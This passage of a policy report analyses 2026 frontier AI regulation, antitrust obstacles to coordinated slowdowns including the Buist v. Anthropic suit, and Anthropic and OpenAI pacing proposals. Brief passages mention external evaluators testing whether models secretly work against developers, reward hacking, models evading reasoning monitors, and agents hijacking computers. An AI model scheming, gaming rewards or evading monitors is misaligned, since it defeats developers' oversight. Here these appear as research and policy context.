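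| | Who checks the developer | Power to stop it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan | CAISI before release, private auditors every year | None for CAISI | A company's proposal, not a bill |
| Frontier Act | Private assessors with a government licence | The commerce secretary can suspend development | Introduced in July, no sign of passage |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not its main concern | Developers must be able to shut systems down | Introduced in July, no sign of passage |

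Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. Other proposals go further. Anthropic published a framework in June under which the government could block or reverse releases that fail its tests, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

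### Objections to binding rules

Legislatures work slowly, and a rule that fits one generation of models may not fit the next. The computing threshold is the usual example. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports the criticism that a fixed threshold might eventually cover routine models and miss smaller ones that more efficient training had made dangerous. The threshold may already be hard to apply. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, yet New York expects Anthropic to register too. When a developer does not publish how much computing it has used, outsiders can only estimate the amount.

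The EU can respond to such changes by designating a model directly. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues more generally that compulsory transparency is the right way to start when technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues likewise see SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence that later rules will need. These are good arguments for starting with disclosure. But SB 53 stays relevant as technology changes partly because it lets each company set its own level of safety, which is also why it does little to stop companies from lowering their standards together.

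The laws passed so far place a light burden on small firms. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, but the main penalties do not apply to it. The revenue test may be too generous. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell could train a frontier model while avoiding most of the duties, including precautions its larger rivals must take. Concern about the burden on small firms has more force against compulsory audits and evaluations, which Khan compares to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. Whether OpenAI's plan would lead to regulatory capture by protecting established companies depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays.

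Regulation could drive AI work abroad, and Askell and colleagues warned that AI companies can relocate easily. The newer laws reduce the advantage of moving because they apply to models offered in their markets. New York's covers models that are "developed, deployed, or operating" even partly in the state, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the law can apply wherever a company has its headquarters. A developer that moved to Texas would have the same duties for as long as New Yorkers used its models. It could escape them only by giving up the New York market, which would cost far more than publishing a framework and filing reports. Heavier duties could change this calculation, especially in Europe, where an American company could release its best models late or not at all. The laws do not reach a foreign developer that offers nothing in these markets.

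## Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

The laws in California, New York and the EU do not regulate how fast developers may advance. Developers that wanted to slow down together would have to agree to do so themselves, but American antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce.

### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A literal reading would ban many ordinary business deals, so the Supreme Court has long held that the section forbids only unreasonable restraints, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in an analysis of AI slowdown agreements.

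Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal "per se". If companies agree to fix prices, divide up markets, rig bids or restrict output, a plaintiff only has to prove that they agreed, and their reasons don't matter. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A court would probably apply the rule of reason if two developers jointly designed a test for hacking ability. But it might treat an agreement not to train a larger model before June as illegal per se, because it could see the agreement as a limit on output.

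Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a developer can slow down on its own without violating it. But the developer then risks being overtaken, which is the problem an agreement would solve.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

In a coordinated pause, developers stop certain work together when a stated condition is met. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, published by GovAI in 2023, worked out the most detailed scheme for one:

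1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, does the same with similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

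Suppose developer A finds that its new model can help design a pathogen. If A stops alone, its rival B takes the lead, so A has a reason to test less thoroughly or to explain the result away. If B has to stop too, A loses much less by being honest. But B may lose months even though none of its own models has failed a test. Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause and which models count as similar. They also warn that if each developer hires its own auditor, a developer that is behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

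They describe four versions of the scheme, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What commits a developer to pause | Who checks | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, though staff may blow the whistle | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers, with penalties | The other developers | High |
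| Mutual auditor | A contract between each developer and a shared auditor | The auditor | Medium |
| Required pausing | A law | A regulator | Largely gone |

Voluntary pauses are safe under antitrust law because each developer decides for itself, but there is little reason to expect them to work. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

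An agreement to pause is riskier because competitors promise one another to hold back products, and a court could condemn that without considering their reasons. Alaga and Schuett, who disclaim any expertise in antitrust law, suggested that developers could avoid the problem by each signing a separate agreement with a shared auditor instead of contracting with one another. But competitors can run a cartel through a middleman, and Felstead is less confident because a failed test at one company would still stop work at another.

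Developers that agree to slow down need some way to detect cheating, but exchanging details of their unreleased models would show each the others' plans. An auditor avoids this problem because it can inspect each developer's model and tell the others only that they have to stop.

If a law required the pause, developers would not need to agree on one among themselves. Alaga and Schuett thought such a law was less likely than a private agreement, and considered the mutual auditor the best compromise between what would be good for society and what developers might accept.

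Of the private agreements to slow down, the one that binds developers least is also the safest for them legally. A credible pause needs firm commitments, notice of failed tests, verification and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that these same features would show a court that an agreement exists and what its terms are. In the race models, pledges held because signers punished those who broke them, but a contract that set out such punishments would be among the best evidence against its signatories.

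Legal risk can also turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game at the start, two careful developers got 3 each, and one that rushed while its rival was careful got 2. Suppose the developers can trust each other only by signing a formal agreement, and each expects lawsuits over it to reduce its payoff by 1.5. Each then gets only 1.5 when both are careful, so each would do better by rushing while the other is careful.

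### Why safety is a weak defence

The obvious defence of a pause, that it would prevent a disaster, resembles an argument the Supreme Court rejected in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An association of engineers had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its own case.

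The decision weakens a safety defence even if a court applies the rule of reason. Under that rule, judges weigh effects on competition, and avoiding a catastrophe is not clearly such an effect. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that the ruling may also prevent enforcement agencies from trading off competition against safety. The expert worries that once officials accept safety as an excuse, they will have to consider many other social goals.

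AI developers could try to distinguish their case from the engineers' case. The worst dangers of AI fall largely on people who are not party to any sale, and Felstead thinks a court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test. Such a pause would also be temporary, while the engineers had banned competitive bidding as a standing rule. These arguments are respectable, but no court has accepted them yet, and a company's lawyers have to decide whether to risk years of litigation. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

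Safety is a better defence when cooperation doesn't limit output. If developers pool their research on safeguards, customers may get better products sooner. Holland & Knight expects courts to view a promise to slow down collectively very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

### The request for a waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. Part of the plan was for developers in democratic countries to agree on limits, though he acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging". The government would not have to take part in the discussions, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic,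 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded three days later. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in Washington, as quoted in a legal analysis on Mondaq. In business, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but companies had reason to take the remark seriously because the FTC and the Justice Department both enforce federal antitrust law.

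OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said on the same day that the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust exemption to discuss it with them (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Sam Altman likewise wrote that OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

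OpenAI and Anthropic may disagree less than this suggests. Lehane was referring to safety discussions, and companies can probably warn each other about a jailbreak without a waiver. An agreement to limit how much computing each company uses for training is much riskier legally. Amodei's phrase "safety conversations" blurs this difference, because permission to talk would be of little use if any resulting agreement remained illegal.

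On September 17, Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that the administration was considering whether to update its cybersecurity information-sharing guidance to address AI. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, argued that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

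The companies later seem to have sought much more than a narrow waiver for conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. As of early December, neither Congress nor the agencies appear to have granted one.

### Buist v. Anthropic

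The day after Woodward spoke, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. Their complaint, in *Buist v. Anthropic*, makes a single claim under Section 1 (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs are asking for triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

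The plaintiffs say that the companies formed a cartel in public. Within about an hour of Amodei's essay, Musk wrote "Dario is right." Altman soon agreed and said that OpenAI would take the first of the essay's three steps, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path. The plaintiffs also allege that representatives of the companies had been meeting regularly in a working group since July.

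The public statements are weaker evidence of an agreement than they may look, because a person can agree with an essay without entering into an agreement with its author. The step Altman accepted, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, does not require competitors to coordinate, as Holland & Knight notes. The working group could matter more if its members discussed how fast to train and release models as well as safety methods.

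The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. They argue that subscribers pay for future improvements as well as today's model, so they are overcharged if improvement slows and the monthly price stays the same. Suppose competition would have made a $20 monthly subscription worth $24, but an agreement kept its value at $20. Ten million subscribers would lose $480 million in a year, and the companies could have to pay three times that, or $1.44 billion. The plaintiffs concede that no effect on products has appeared yet, because developing a model takes months, but they say the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and to release new models.

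Even if such a claim is unlikely to succeed, its size could discourage cooperation. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Based on the figures above, a developer would risk far more money by agreeing to slow down than by breaking its own safety framework.

The plaintiffs do not claim that AI is safe. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said it "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled safety. In the complaint, the plaintiffs object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", much as the Supreme Court did in the engineers' case. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

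The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on October 27 (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By November 16 the judge had refused to let the company separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The first case conference is due on December 23. The court does not appear to have decided whether the complaint describes a violation of the law, and it has not found any of the companies liable.

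### Ways to make cooperation lawful

Developers and officials can reduce the antitrust risk in several ways, but most of these would protect shared safety work and leave an agreement to slow down open to legal challenge.

| Route | Shared safety work | Agreed slowdown | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Covers technical threats and flaws | Not covered | Still possible |
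| Business review letter | Covers the plan a company describes | Possible in theory | Still possible |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Covers joint research and testing | Excluded | Possible, without triple damages |
| New agency guidelines | Could cover it | Could promise a fuller hearing | Still possible |
| New statute | Could cover it | Could permit or require it | Could rule them out |

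In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could share information about cyberattacks with little antitrust risk if the sharing was properly designed. The statement covered technical details, such as the signs of an attack and ways to block it, but not prices, output or business plans. Most of what the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange looks similar to those technical details. In 2015 Congress went further and exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat information for cybersecurity purposes. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that this exemption already covers some AI safety research, but recommends that Congress mention AI explicitly.

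A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review of a particular plan. The company describes what it intends to do, and the department explains how it would apply the law. This process suits Woodward's offer to hear specific concerns. However, the department's answer does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, although judges may find it persuasive. A developer would also have to reveal its plan to the agency that might later prosecute it.

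The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research stronger protection. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. Joint experiments and tests of AI models could qualify, but the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress allow such restrictions when companies can show that the restrictions reduce a particular risk. The process would be transparent, limited in time and open to review.

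New guidelines may come sooner. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidance on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so the opposition to an exemption may not extend to clearer guidance. The agencies are now revising the guidelines, which they last issued in 2000 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026)). The agencies could state when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason, but they cannot create an exemption without Congress.

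Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a special antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance. Several doubted that Congress would write a good exemption. One expert pointed to a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety.

Those doubts apply less to a law that orders a pause than to one that lets companies arrange their own. Under an order, competitors would not have to negotiate, and a developer that refused to cooperate would have to stop too. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Guidance is probably enough for incident reports, joint tests and shared safeguards, but developers would almost certainly need legislation from Congress for a binding slowdown.

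### The regulatory capture objection

Many critics suspect that Amodei's plan would lead to regulatory capture. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* connects this suspicion to the economist George Stigler's argument, made in the 1970s, that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them.

Ferguson objects above all to the companies asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" while also asking for permission to cooperate. Barriers and cooperation could each make the other more profitable. For example, a rule requiring audits that cost $50 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion, but a tenth of everything raised by a start-up with $500 million. If the established companies can also agree to slow down, they can sell their current models for longer and spend less on new ones,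 while the rule keeps out newcomers who might have disrupted the agreement.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere, which competes with these companies, wrote that if AI is as important as its developers believe, "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules for it. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had praised the companies for accepting responsibility under the Accord, called the legislation that Amodei proposed in November "regulatory capture," Axios reported.

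Other critics look at who would gain from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that the evaluators Amodei favours appear to have ties to Anthropic. If so, a company could influence both the limits and the people who check compliance with them.

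A rule can protect both the public and established companies, which makes it easier for those companies to support. Critics therefore don't have to show that Amodei is insincere, but a company's profit from a rule does not prove that the danger is imaginary.

The best approach is to let companies cooperate only within narrow limits and under outside supervision. Felstead rejects a general antitrust exemption for AI developers and wants conditions that stop safety work from becoming a cover for ordinary collusion. Lawyers writing on Mondaq recommend defining the project narrowly, restricting the exchange of sensitive information, leaving each company to make its own decisions and checking whether the arrangement shuts others out. In practice, companies would not discuss prices, customers or release dates at the meetings. A government official could attend and keep a record, smaller developers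 could join, and the permission could expire after a year unless officials renewed it.

These conditions would make it harder for companies to use safety talks to fix prices or to exclude rivals from the talks. They fit a slowdown less well, because companies that agree on its pace are no longer deciding independently how fast to develop their models. A public body would have to set the limit for a slowdown, or at least approve it.

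Supervision also doesn't reduce the cost of regulation for newcomers, which is half of Ferguson's complaint. Lawmakers would have to address that cost separately, for example by exempting models well below the frontier or paying for small developers' tests. A limit on the most advanced models would at first restrict the leaders most and give companies such as Cohere time to catch up. It would be a barrier to a newcomer only if that newcomer was about to overtake the leaders.

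## Proposals of 2026 to slow AI development together

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed ways for developers to slow down together, and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. The early proposals left open how fast developers could go and who would decide. The later ones are more specific, but Anthropic wants the law to set the limits, while OpenAI wants developers to agree on them.

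### An offer to pause if others do

On June 4, Anthropic's research institute published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the institute. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. More code does not mean proportionally better models, but the essay warned that AI capable of building its own successors "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", Fortune reported.

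Anthropic also wrote in the essay that if developers could verify that others had stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" (quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*). The others would have to include several well-resourced developers in more than one country, all stopping under the same conditions. Nobody has built such a verification system. Anthropic compared the problem to nuclear treaties but expected cheating to be harder to stop, because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in To Vima).

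Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, called the offer a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. David Sacks told the company, "you want the government to save us from... you".

Marcus was right that Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer in June, since nobody could meet its condition, and "we expect" is weaker than "we will". But a sincere developer in an assurance game would also make a conditional offer. Anthropic promised to research verification, and how much it spends on that research will be better evidence of its sincerity than the offer was.

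### What employees asked for

On July 28, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan reported in Fortune in July that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the statement had 1,224 signatures the next day and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

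The signatories wanted the ability to slow AI development, and left others to decide when and how much to slow it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. But in a prisoner's dilemma, tools for verifying a slowdown would achieve little without penalties. The signatories seem to think the situation is closer to an assurance game, in which each company would prefer to slow down if it knew the others would too. That is encouraging, but most of the signatories do not decide company strategy, and investors may see the payoffs differently.

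### Amodei's three steps

In the September essay that led to the dispute over antitrust law, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

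Amodei proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it making models safer. Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have been premature, because models were then too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. In the essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step but gave no figure for how much slower development should be.

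### Embedded evaluators so far

An embedded evaluator could see how a company trains a model and what staff do with it in-house, which an outsider testing the finished model cannot. The evaluator could check, for example, whether researchers had started using a new model earlier than the company had promised. Amodei compares the role to that of the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Such evaluators could also shorten the time a developer can cheat unnoticed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the length of that time determined whether pacing would last.

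Anthropic has given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, stronger rights than it has given other outside evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute the redactions without revealing the redacted material. By contrast, SecureBio, which is reviewing what Anthropic wrote about biological and chemical weapons in its August risk report, needs approval to publish.

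METR has since estimated that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. The estimate supports what Amodei had already said, so publishing it only mildly tested METR's independence. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration and other findings that had shaped METR's view of the risk.

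Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access, and in November the company signed agreements with four organisations. It was under pressure at the time, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California had just sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

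Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed, Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, and Transluce will check whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are adequate.

Apollo's terms at OpenAI are tighter than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, and speak only to employees the company has authorised, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

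Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise. This conclusion seems right, at least for Apollo, because an evaluator limited to agreed questions can check a company's answers but is unlikely to discover a problem nobody thought to ask about. METR has more freedom, since it can decide what to investigate in one of its two assessments. Both developers also choose their own evaluators, as companies do under the Accord.

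### A law that sets the pace

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, which proposed five principles for legislation:

1. Developers assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it in-house, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
3. Embedded evaluators check that the company's safety practices are adequate and work as described.
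4. Developers wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. The government blocks models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. This power would cover the part of the race that takes place inside companies, which pre-release testing largely misses. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He also wants states to still be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, whereas OpenAI's June plan would have overridden state laws on the same risks.

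Much would depend on how regulators judged whether safety had improved enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that risk assessments and tests would constrain a company determined to satisfy them only on paper. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote a framework for California's SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is still weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) nevertheless prefers having governments make these decisions to letting companies weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

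### What a waiting period would slow

Amodei suggests starting with a wait of 60 to 90 days for models with "significantly greater capabilities". A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. During the wait, the developer could not use the new model to improve the capabilities of future ones, but its researchers could keep working with the previous model. The wait would therefore remove only the extra speed gained from using the new model.

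If the new model makes research r times as fast as the old one, and the wait is w days, each generation loses about

w × (1 − 1/r)

days. Suppose a new model makes research one and a half times as fast. In a 90-day wait with the old model, researchers do what they could have done in 60 days with the new one, so they lose 30 days. If the new model makes research three times as fast, they lose 60. The wait slows development most when each model greatly speeds up work on its successor, which is the situation Amodei wants to prevent from running out of control.

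Lifland estimates that the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, presumably because more generations of models would have had to wait by then. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions from the AI Futures Project's model of how progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. They assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. If the rule covered only much stronger models, a developer could improve its models in many small steps and argue that none was large enough to count.

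### OpenAI's capability limits

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it became too intelligent for people to understand. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and to raise each limit only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. Developers would use a measure called perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to decide when a model has reached a limit.

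Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose a model gave the two tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, and taking the square root averages over the two tokens, giving 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that average, so here it is 4. The model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

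OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and 0.91 for GPT-4, which could reason in writing. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as usual, the perplexity itself fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 across these models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

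That uncertainty is the main argument for the measure. A test of hacking measures only hacking, and models soon master most tests. Perplexity, by contrast, has kept falling as models gained new, unplanned abilities. Pachocki would like developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. If the limit were 0.70, every developer would have to stop there until such a monitor existed.

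Pachocki acknowledges that developers' figures are hard to compare because they use different data, and that OpenAI calculates its own on internal code that outsiders cannot see. He also acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

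### Kaplan's objections to perplexity

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, responded on December 4 by publishing the equivalent figures for Claude. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that its measure would miss much of what makes models capable, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese news report. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks such as writing working code. This can make it much more capable without changing the perplexity of the model they started from. Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with scores on a general index of capability, where higher is better:

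| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure once it became a limit. A limit on pretraining alone might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals its developer did not intend. He would rather combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, embedded evaluators and a waiting period.

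These figures are strong evidence against using perplexity as the only limit, but weaker evidence against OpenAI's proposal, which would also use other evaluations. Kaplan also concedes part of OpenAI's concern about monitoring, since models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Every simple measure so far seems to miss some of the models it was meant to cover. The California and New York laws set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer.

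The proposals differ in who would decide and what would allow work to continue:

| | Who sets the limit | What triggers it | Who checks | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's offer, June | Developers, by agreement | Other leading developers verifiably stopping | A verification system that nobody has built | Left to the agreement |
| Employees' statement, July | Left open | A later decision that slowing is necessary | Tools that the government would help build | Left open |
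| Amodei, September | Developers in democracies, then governments | Progress that outruns safety work | Embedded evaluators | Safety work catching up |
| Amodei, November | The law and a government agency | A much stronger model, or a capability threshold | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The end of the wait, or better safeguards |
| OpenAI, November | Developers, by agreement | Perplexity and other evaluations | Not specified | Proof of adequate safeguards |

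### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic slowed some of its own work without waiting for a law or an agreement. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if safety progress was insufficient by then. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on better ones. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

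Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He used the same model of AI progress and thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed only one training run. Its staff can keep improving their methods and using existing models in the meantime, so the January run should benefit from most of what they learn.

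This estimate is therefore weak evidence about whether one company can slow AI by itself. If every developer delayed one training run by six weeks but continued its research, AI might also be slowed by only days. Comparing the waiting periods is fairer. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up while AI was taking over research, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's plan would postpone them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively. Each day of waiting delays automation by about the same amount in either case, but a legal requirement could make a much longer wait feasible.

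A company acting alone also cannot delay a capability for the world by more than its lead. Suppose developer A would reach a dangerous capability on March 1 and its rival B on March 31. If only A stops all work for six weeks, it reaches the capability on April 12, but B still reaches it on March 31, so the world gets a delay of 30 days and A falls behind B. If both stop for six weeks, the delay is the full 42 days and A stays ahead. With leads of only a few months, no developer could sustain a delay of 3.5 to 5 months by itself for long.

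Anthropic delayed its next model partly to make time for safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This work is valuable even if the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

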